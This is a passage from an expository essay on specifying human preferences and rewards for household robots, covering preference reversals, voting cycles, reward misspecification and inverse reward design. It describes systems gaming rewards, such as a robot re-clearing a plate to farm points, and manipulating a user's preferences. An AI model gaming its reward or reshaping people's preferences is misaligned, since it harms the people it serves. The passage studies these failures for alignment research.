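She may have a preference but be unable to tell what it is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish two reasons why someone might be unable to choose. She may have a single utility function but fail to notice small differences in it, or she may judge by several utility functions that disagree. Her response to the quieter wheels is consistent with both. Suppose ordinary visits are worth 10 to her, staying out 10.6 and quiet visits 11.2, and she cannot detect differences of less than 1. She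 will then prefer quiet visits to ordinary ones but be unable to rank either against staying out, although her utility function ranks all three. A larger improvement would help distinguish the two explanations. If she has one utility function, any improvement of more than 2 points must make her prefer the visits to staying out. If safety and privacy are separate values for her, she may remain undecided even after improvements that she considers large.

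Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that some people's preferences really are incomplete, citing experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023). Incompleteness is hard to test for because people nearly always pick an option when an experimenter insists, and their pick does not show that they ranked the options.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting data for AI systems has exactly this fault. Somebody sees two options and has to choose one, and the form has no box for "I can't compare these". They model what happens when a person with two utility functions has to answer anyway. She weighs one value against the other, but the weights shift a little each time. Let a be the advantage of visits in safety, b their disadvantage in privacy, t her average weight on safety, and τ the amount by which the weight varies. If the variation is small, the probability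 that she picks visits is approximately

Φ( (ta − (1 − t)b) / (τ(a + b)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a and b are both 6, t is 0.55 and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 and the probability is about 69 per cent. A robot that assumes a complete ordering will conclude that she prefers visits and makes a mistake nearly a third of the time. In fact she makes no mistakes, and whenever one option is better on both counts she always picks it.

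Benavoli and colleagues call current methods of aligning AI with human preferences "flawed from the start" for this reason. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model, since inconsistent answers could come from either ordinary slips or shifting weights. The two explanations predict different results if we double both the safety gain and the privacy loss. Ordinary slips should become rarer because more is at stake, but with shifting weights the answer stays at 69 per cent. Researchers could also let people say that they can't compare two options, although a robot would then have to learn several utility functions instead of one, and would be uncertain more often.

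Another objection is that incomplete preferences are irrational because somebody can exploit them. Suppose the woman has paid for quiet visits. A salesman offers to switch the robot to staying out, and she may agree because she doesn't consider this worse. He then offers to switch it to ordinary visits, and she may agree again because she doesn't consider these worse than staying out. She now has ordinary visits, although she preferred the quiet ones she started with, and the salesman has the quiet wheels. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, Johan Gustafsson used a money pump in 2022 to argue that rational preferences are complete.

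In 2023 Elliott Thornley pointed out that the woman can avoid the trap if she never accepts an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up quiet visits, so she refuses ordinary ones and keeps the robot in the hall. That same year, Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule of this kind that protects an agent with incomplete preferences from all such schemes. The disagreement is now about whether past choices should matter. Gustafsson accepts a principle on which a rational choice depends only on the options that are still ahead. Someone who had never owned the quiet wheels could reasonably choose ordinary visits over staying out, so by this principle the woman could too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's and Petersen's arguments count against the principle. This seems right for a robot, because keeping a record of refused offers takes it very little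 effort.

Even a successful money pump would only give the woman a reason to complete her preferences, not a reason to put safety before privacy or privacy before safety. If the manufacturer ranks the two for her, the robot will reliably promote the same one in every house where it works, even though the people there never chose it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think gaps in preferences can be useful. A robot whose preferences are complete within each job but do not rank one job against another would do its best to clear the table when asked, and would have no reason to steer the person away from choosing the oven job instead. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. They also expect that people can weigh their values in most everyday decisions, so gaps in preferences probably matter more in the father's bedroom than at the dinner table.

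### Answers that depend on the question

Even when people do rank their options, the ranking can depend on how somebody asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a small prize and the other a modest chance of a large one. For example:

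- The safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth nearly the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. If both answers came from the same ordering, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

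In the first experiment, 173 male students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, without playing any of them. They chose the safer bet about half the time but gave it the higher price in only 12 per cent of cases. Of the 173, 127 reversed every time they had the opportunity: whenever they had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the riskier one. The second experiment asked for the highest price people would pay. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, after long instructions on why it was in their interest to name an honest price. They answered everything three times, with reminders of what they had said before. Lichtenstein and Slovic's figures give these rates of reversal:

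| Experiment | People | Price they named | Of choices for the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Of choices for the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | To sell, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | To buy, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | To sell, real money | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. If the students in the first experiment had one ordering and made random slips in reporting it, their choices must have been nearly random, because the choices split evenly between the bets while the prices heavily favoured the riskier one. But the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when their choices contradicted their prices.

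Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the riskier bet's loss was compared with the safer bet's, the more people chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected which bet people priced higher (0.55), but not which they chose (−0.03).

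The pair repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report that the gamblers also reversed their preferences and used different strategies for choosing than for pricing.

Economists were sceptical of the psychologists' work, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, openly set out to discredit it as it applied to economics. Their experiments used tighter controls, including real payments, to test whether the reversals came from how the psychologists had run their studies. The reversals persisted and seemed to become more common when people were paid, although later researchers questioned the measure behind that comparison. Grether and Plott concluded that the data, taken at face value, suggest that no principle of optimisation lies behind even the simplest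 human choices.

However, Cox and Grether made preference reversals less frequent in 1996, as Collins and James (2015) recount. In other experiments, people traded bets in repeated auctions, and the reversals shrank in money terms as the auctions went on. People may already have an ordering and need practice to report it accurately, but it is equally possible that the practice gave them one. Either way, few people get repeated feedback on how much they value something like an unfinished jigsaw.

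In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than merely revealing ones they already had. He asks in what sense preferences exist if two equally legitimate ways of asking about them give different orderings.

Robot designers can ask about preferences in the same two ways. An engineer setting penalties for a planner's soft goals asks for numbers, such as how many points the family would give up to keep the jigsaw whole. An engineer who wants a ranking asks which of two rooms the family would rather come home to. The experiments used bets with stated amounts of money, so they do not show that a family's answers about furniture would reverse as often, but they are a reason to check both kinds of answer before relying on either.

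Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because people construct their preferences, we should look at what they construct them from. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A robot that knew she cared about finishing jigsaws and about having room for dinner could infer something about what she would want on an evening she had never mentioned. It would still have to guess how she would weigh the two values that evening, and the weighing is the stage that seems to depend on the question.

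### Preferences that the robot changes

A family that loves jigsaws in November may be tired of them by March. This is a fairly mild problem for a *fixed* ordering, because the family can tell the robot, which can then switch to a new ordering.

Some changes in a person's preferences make it unclear which preference an assistant should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either ignore the instruction she gave for this situation or overrule an adult's choice about what to eat.

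The problem is worse when the robot itself causes the change in preferences. Suppose it sweeps a woman's jigsaw into its box every evening. After a few months she gives up doing jigsaws and says, truthfully, that she likes having a bare table. The robot is doing very well by her current preferences, but badly by her original ones, because it wore her down until she stopped wanting to do jigsaws.

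Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each of the person's possible states of mind θ. An action can change θ as well as the room. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best according to every R_θ that the person might come to have. The instruction "satisfy her preferences" then has no definite meaning until somebody says which θ counts.

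In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, each showing is worth −100 to him. Once he believes in them, each is worth +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the system scores every step by what Bob thinks at the time. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

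which is more than zero whenever H is greater than 2. The system therefore accepts one bad step in order to create a Bob who is easy to please.

Scoring every step by Bob's original preferences avoids this, as long as those preferences are worth keeping. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Charlie, who initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

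The numbers alone do not distinguish good influence from bad. The same figures could describe a hospital robot if the "conspiracy theories" were physiotherapy exercises, which a patient hates at first and values once she can walk. Most people would welcome that influence. Adding the patient's state of mind to the description of the outcome, in line with the reply about context, does not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that this records which preferences she has at each moment, but does not settle which of them we should use to judge the result.

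One proposal is to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works for changes that come from learning. If she wants the medicine thrown away because she wrongly believes it has expired, the robot should do what she would want if she knew the date. But she learns nothing by losing interest in jigsaws, so her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. They also cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, as the woman with the bare table may have done.

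Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean to serve somebody whose preferences change, and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded influence that the person might reasonably resent. Others were so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing, which would make a household robot of little use. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves such cases.

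### Three people and one jigsaw

Carroll and colleagues compare the problem of combining one person's preferences over time with the problem of combining several people's preferences. The second problem arises in any home with more than one occupant, even if nobody ever changes their mind.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a house, and the robot can leave the jigsaw on the table, move it to the desk on a tray, or sweep it into its box. Ana is doing the jigsaw and wants it disturbed as little as possible. Ben wants the table for dinner but would rather not ruin her work. Carla uses the desk and wants the jigsaw put away, or left on the table if it has to stay out.

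| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Table | Tray | Box |
| Ben | Tray | Box | Table |
| Carla | Box | Table | Tray |

Each of them has a complete and transitive ordering, and the robot has a record of all three. It follows the majority. Ana and Carla prefer the table to the tray, Ana and Ben prefer the tray to the box, and Ben and Carla prefer the box to the table. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no best option and no ordering for the robot to store. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

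If the robot holds two votes, with the winner of the first going into the second, whoever programs the order of the votes decides what happens to the jigsaw. Starting with table against tray leads to the box, starting with tray against box leads to the table, and starting with box against table leads to the tray.

Giving points for each place does not help here. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, every option gets three. Other rules would produce a winner but have their own defects. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete and transitive ordering while also respecting unanimous preferences and ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, without simply copying one person's ranking. A method can escape the theorem if it also uses the strength of people's preferences,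 but then somebody has to decide whether Ana's disappointment is greater than Carla's irritation.

Majority preferences don't always form a cycle. Here, each of the three options is somebody's last choice. If everybody agreed that one of them was not the worst, as people often do about a compromise, there could be no cycle. Many household disputes probably include such an option. Families also settle disputes without adding up preferences, for example by having a rule that nobody touches another person's unfinished project, or that the table is free by seven. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that AI systems in general should follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for the system's role. A rule about unfinished projects would settle the dispute in Ana's favour, but the household still has to agree on it, and it may not cover a guest who sat down at the jigsaw an hour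 ago.

### Missing orderings and hidden ones

A manufacturer can uncover a hidden preference ordering by asking people more or better questions or by watching them for longer, but only if the ordering exists.

The household vote is the clearest case of a missing ordering. The robot knows everything about what Ana, Ben and Carla want, but there is no majority ordering. Influence comes close to this. Bob may have a good ordering before the system acts and a different one afterwards, and asking him more questions at either time will not reveal which ordering the system ought to serve.

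It is less certain that people's preferences are incomplete. If safety and privacy really are separate values for the woman with the elderly father, she has only an incomplete ordering, though a robot could still store it. If she only has trouble detecting small differences, a trial week at each setting might show what she prefers. The experiments on bets are also ambiguous. They show that choices and prices cannot both reflect one ordering accurately, but people may still have an ordering that their choices reflect fairly well and their prices distort. This is roughly what one would expect if people set prices by starting from the prize and adjusting too little. The reversals alone cannot prove Slovic's view that the ordering often forms during the questioning.

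Changes in preference with context are the weakest reason for saying that no ordering exists. The person who wants the robot to leave the glass with her guest, and to take it once the guest has finished, is consistent. But she could state her whole ordering only by foreseeing every situation in which the robot might use it, and the author of a script failed for lack of the same foresight.

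## Reward functions that leave something out

Suppose that a family does agree about its jigsaw, and that its preferences are as steady as an engineer could wish. The engineer still has to turn them into numbers. A common way is to choose some features of a course of events, such as how many things the robot clears, and give each a weight. The reward for a course of events ξ is then a weighted sum:

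r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ),

where φ₁ to φₙ measure the features and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The robot compares its options by their totals and takes the highest.

Leaving a feature out of a reward function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A preference ordering that omits a feature can leave two outcomes tied, but a reward function that adds up features such as time rarely does, because two plans nearly always differ by at least a second. Even the smallest gain in an included feature then outweighs any loss in the omitted one.

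### Points for a clear table

Suppose the engineer gives the robot 10 points for each thing it clears from the table and 0.1 points for each second it saves out of five minutes. If it clears n things in t seconds, its reward is

R = 10n + 0.1(300 − t).

The robot spends 120 seconds on the plates, the glass, the laptop and the medicine. It then needs 60 seconds to slide the jigsaw carefully onto a tray, or 15 seconds to scrape it into its box.

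| What the robot does with the jigsaw | Things cleared | Seconds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it on the table | 4 | 120 | 40 + 18 = 58 |
| Slides it onto the tray | 5 | 180 | 50 + 12 = 62 |
| Scrapes it into its box | 5 | 135 | 50 + 16.5 = 66.5 |

The robot scrapes the jigsaw away because this saves 45 seconds and earns 4.5 more points than using the tray. Adjusting the two weights won't help. If each second is worth b points, scraping scores 45b more points than using the tray, so it scores higher for any positive b and ties if b is zero.

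The engineer could add a penalty of 6 points for breaking up a jigsaw. Scraping then earns 60.5 points, so the robot uses the tray, and every test with an empty tray goes well. But when a visitor puts a teapot on the tray, the robot scrapes the jigsaw away for 60.5 points instead of leaving it for 58. Only a penalty above 8.5 would prevent this, and the engineer can't discover that from tests with an empty tray, because the robot behaves the same in them whether the penalty is 6 or 60.

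*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes three kinds of mistake in reward functions. In *misweighting*, the reward has the right features but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward has the wrong *ontology* if it measures a stand-in for what the designer cares about, such as noise instead of breakage. It has the wrong *scope* if it measures the right thing in too small an area, for instance by counting damage on the table but not on the floor.

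A designer can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. If the robot earns 10 points every time it takes something off the table, it can put a plate back and clear it again. In a 30-second round, it loses 3 points for time and earns 10, so it can keep gaining 7 points per round without finishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep a robot at that step if it maximises its long-run average reward.

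### The rewards that people write

Experts make mistakes of this kind too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars that learn from rewards, and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare the score for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

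Knox and colleagues also worked out how much risk each function would accept. If G is the total reward for a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes),

where p is the probability of arriving. Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90. Then p is 0.9, and a car that crashes on almost one trip in ten should still set off. None of the nine functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the team's rough estimate. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that.

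These were research papers, and one of the nine was about a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. A small penalty also has a practical purpose, because a car that is penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the car improves.

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their numbers had adjusted the reward until the car drove satisfactorily. This probably catches glaring faults, but it can fit the reward to the situations that the team happened to test, as with the six-point penalty. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

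Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) write in *Expectation Alignment* that people are well known to put into the reward both what they want done and their ideas about how to do it. They cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023).

Engineers can now have a language model write the reward. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on finding rewards for behaviour that a user specifies, cites several such systems, including REvolve, which improves rewards over successive generations using human feedback, and RF-Agent, which searches through a tree of candidates. A language model has learned from a lot of text about what people value, so it may well include a penalty for broken jigsaws that an engineer would forget. But a system that repeatedly writes, tests and revises a reward also automates trial and error. If none of its tests includes a jigsaw, nothing in the process favours a reward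 that protects one.

A designer can also check a finished reward against a person's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches the person's. The paper warns that the result may mislead if their stated preferences don't reflect what they really think. The experiments in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other show that this worry is realistic.

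### When the robot never stops improving its score

In the table example, the family loses one jigsaw. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens if a robot keeps raising an incomplete score indefinitely.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L quantities that a person values, and her utility U rises with each of them. A second function, C, also rises with each quantity and must stay at or below zero, because limited resources make it impossible to keep increasing everything. The robot's score is a *proxy reward*, a function written down by the designer that leaves out some of what the person wants because it depends on only some of the L quantities.

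Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still use up a little of it to gain more of something the score includes.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but rewards only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which gives a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20, so a designer who checked early on would have found that utility was rising. If no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends at about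 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1.

The second theorem is stronger. The robot will eventually reduce the person's utility to any level we choose, however low, provided that some missing quantity can fall far enough. This holds however the robot optimises the score and whichever quantities the score includes. It requires that, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact*. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere hurt at least as much as before. If gains and losses always balanced at the same rate, the robot could keep trading one for another without making the person any worse off.

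The theorem is therefore of little relevance to a single evening's work, because the robot can do only limited damage to a jigsaw and runs out of things to clear. It is more relevant to a robot that runs a household for years and can keep drawing on something its score omits, such as the family's savings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the result. In one, the robot leaves everything missing from its score unchanged, so that a suitably written score rises only when utility does. The robot must then avoid changing things that nobody has listed, and penalties for side effects are meant to prevent such changes.

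In the other, the person keeps updating the score. This doesn't protect her from a robot that might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before her next update, and she would do best to switch such a robot off at once. But if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never uses up more than it needs, she can be sure of an improvement under two conditions. She must always reward the quantities that matter most to her at that moment, relative to the resources they take, and the robot must change the world slowly compared with how often she updates the score. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against leaving an incomplete reward unchanged than against using one.

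### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also allow for the designer's mistakes when it interprets the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through any lava on its route.

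Their robot instead treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w\* the weights that would express her wishes, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The robot assumes that she chose weights that work well in that environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ contains the average features of the routes that the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the ones she wants:

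P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely the robot considered w beforehand, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward that Alice could have written.

Alice's environment contained no lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore does not affect the fraction, and her reward leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before. Alice did have grass in mind, however, and a bad weight on it would have caused bad routes.

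The robot next samples plausible weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case score across them. Suppose the table-clearing robot learns that its designer tested the original reward only on tables without jigsaws, so it considers values of −20, 0 and +20 points for breaking one up. In the worst case, scraping the jigsaw away earns 66.5 − 20 = 46.5 points, so the robot chooses the tray instead.

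However, the designer never tested a jigsaw on a tray either. If the robot is just as uncertain about that, the tray earns only 62 − 20 = 42 points in the worst case, so the robot leaves the jigsaw where it is, which earns 58. This protects the jigsaw, but the table stays cluttered even though the tray was empty. The choice also depends on counting the present state of the room as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several neutral points and found that the method's performance varied substantially.

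They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the easier versions, the robot could identify each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it had 50 measurements for each square and no indicator for lava. The robots that used the method entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. All of them did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as target.

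Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method works only if the robot's set of possible rewards includes something close to the right one, and the team considered only weighted sums. It also requires a lot of computation. The experiment included no human designers, so it doesn't show whether real people make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

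A designer can give the robot better evidence by testing the reward in more varied situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that looks for situations likely to expose a faulty reward. In a driving simulation, one of the most revealing situations was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but led to a crash. In tests with simulated designers, this search improved the reward faster than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked difficult. However, the software can only find situations that its simulator can produce.

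### A sound reward for a different world

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice understands the environment she has in mind, even if the robot ends up in a different one. Mechergui and Sreedharan drop this assumption.

Suppose a woman believes that her jigsaw is lying on a board. She gives the robot 10 points for lifting it off the table and no penalty for breaking it, because a jigsaw on a board won't fall apart. Her reward function would work if the board were there, but her son has borrowed it, so the jigsaw ends up in pieces on the floor when the robot lifts it. She left out the penalty because she thought the jigsaw couldn't break, not because she forgot about the jigsaw or didn't care about it.

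Mechergui and Sreedharan represent what she wants as a set of *expectations*, each a limit on how often the robot should be in certain states. The limit for "jigsaw in pieces" is zero. Her reward is *human-sufficient*, meaning that all the behaviour she thinks it might produce would meet her expectations in the world as she imagines it. It is also *misspecified*, meaning that at least one of the best ways to maximise it in the robot's actual world would not meet them.

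They prove that in some cases no reward is right in both worlds. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person thinks the reverse. Any reward she would approve makes the robot press the wrong switch.

The proof depends on rewarding the press itself rather than the state it leads to. In the example, the robot can't act once it reaches either state, so it earns nothing there. If she could reward it for arriving at the safe state, the same reward would work in both worlds. This supports the standard textbook advice, cited by Knox and colleagues, to reward outcomes and leave the method to the machine.

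Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot work out which states the person might expect it to reach or avoid, and ask her about those that matter for its plan. They tested this on simulated grids of up to 144 squares. Depending on the grid, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and then met every expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

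The comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because the simplified version didn't calculate a range of possible rewards. Also, the users were simulated and always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly how they imagined the world. A real robot would first have to discover that the woman believed in the board.

### Tasks that no sum can express

Even a designer who forgets nothing and understands the room perfectly may face a task that no *Markov* reward can capture. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks exist. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier.

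Suppose a robot has to put away a jar and then its lid, and there are two cupboards, A and B. Either cupboard will do, as long as both things go into the same one. When the robot is about to put away the lid, its description of the state doesn't include where it put the jar.

- If the jar is in A, the lid should go in A too, so A has to earn more than B for the lid.
- If the jar is in B, the lid should go in B too, so B has to earn more than A for the lid.

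No pair of numbers can satisfy both conditions. The same problem arises in an example from Abel and colleagues, in which a robot on a grid may choose any direction but must then always move in that direction.

The engineer can solve the problem by adding the jar's location to the description of the state, so that the reward for the lid can depend on it. The problem arises because the state is missing information, and adding memory can often fix this, though it creates many more states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines when Markovian rewards can express three other classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that depend on attitudes to risk.

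Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. The procedure needs a complete description of a finite environment, and nobody has a complete description of an open one. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A robot manufacturer could therefore find a suitable reward for each home it tested but be unable to use the same reward in every home.

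### How contracts cope with gaps

People also give each other incomplete instructions, and lawyers and economists have long studied how people cope with them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because nobody can think of everything, drafting takes time, and some things are hard to describe or to prove in court. Parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Engineers leave gaps in rewards for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting mistakes "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

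The main example is a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. One day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded on the same terms would ignore the vase and might knock it over.

The worker knows that courts and custom add implied terms to the contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. She can also tell when the usual rule doesn't apply. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind if she breaks the vase while delivering them.

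Part of this could carry over to a robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot could predict which actions the community would consider wrong and subtract points for them. In 2018, when they wrote this, robots had few ways to make such predictions. Vision-language models have since become a plausible source, judging by how often they agreed with people in tests by Sermanet and colleagues. But somebody still has to decide how many points to subtract, and a penalty that is too small will fail in the same way as the six points for the jigsaw.

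The sanctions are harder to apply to robots, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. A robot has no wages to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feels no shame. A court can order its manufacturer to pay for the vase, which gives the company a reason to change the reward function in the next version. This process is slow, and it works only for harm that somebody notices and considers worth a complaint, which would rarely include damage to a jigsaw.

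Economists' advice on incomplete contracts also works differently for robots. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, it may be better to reward that part less. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests don't cover, whereas one on a fixed salary has less reason to. But the salary helps only because the teacher has other reasons to teach well. If the engineer stops rewarding the robot for speed, the tray and the box earn 50 points each, so the robot has no reason to prefer saving the jigsaw to scraping it away.

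A cleaner also can't tell from custom whether this family has given up on its jigsaw. A cleaner who wasn't sure would look for clues, such as pieces sorted by colour, or ask someone before touching the puzzle.

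## Treating the instruction as evidence of what the person wants

A robot can treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants instead of a complete account of it. Inverse reward design treats an engineer's reward function this way. A woman who says "clear the table" has put much less thought into her words than an engineer puts into a reward function, but she chose them for a listener, and the robot can also look at the table for clues.

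### What speakers leave out

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the occasion requires, and no more. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this to robots in *Inferring the Unspoken*, arguing that speakers leave out of their instructions whatever they think the listener can supply. For example, people don't add "and don't put the laptop in the dishwasher", because they assume the listener already knows that.

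A listener can therefore learn something from what an instruction leaves out. Suppose the woman has given up on her jigsaw and wants it back in its box. She will expect a helper to leave a half-finished jigsaw alone, so she will probably mention it. If she says only "clear the table", it is less likely that she wants the jigsaw put away.

Sometimes the words don't describe what the speaker wants at all. In an example from *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a robot has left a box in a walkway and someone says, "Wow, you've really made plenty of room." The right response is to move the box. In other cases the words are correct but incomplete. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests AI agents on unstated requirements, includes a user who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. An agent that silences every call follows the request literally, but the user may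 still want emergency contacts to get through.

### Three readings of one command

We can write this kind of inference with Bayes' rule. Let θ be what the person might want, w her words and x the scene. Then

P(θ | w, x) ∝ P(θ | x) · P(w | θ, x).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely the preference was before she spoke. The second is the chance that somebody with that preference would say those words in that scene. The robot multiplies the two for each candidate preference and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

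Here is the calculation for "clear the table" with three candidates. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the idea that the more her wish would surprise a helper, the more likely she is to say it.

| What she wants | Before she speaks | Chance that she would say "clear the table" | Product | After she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes gone, jigsaw left where it is | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 69% |
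| Table empty, jigsaw kept whole | 40% | 20% | 0.08 | 28% |
| Table empty, jigsaw back in its box | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 3% |

To choose an action, the robot also needs to know how good each result would be under each preference. Suppose the scores are as follows, and the robot averages them using the probabilities in the last column above:

| What the robot does with the jigsaw | If she wants it left | If she wants the table empty and the jigsaw whole | If she wants it boxed | Average |
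|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it on the table | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8.1 |
| Slides it onto the tray | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Sweeps it into its box | −40 | −40 | 10 | −38.3 |

The robot leaves the jigsaw on the table. It would decide against putting it in the box even if breaking up a jigsaw she wanted to keep scored 0 instead of −40, so that score doesn't need to be accurate. The choice between the table and the tray is much closer, and a small change in the scores would reverse it.

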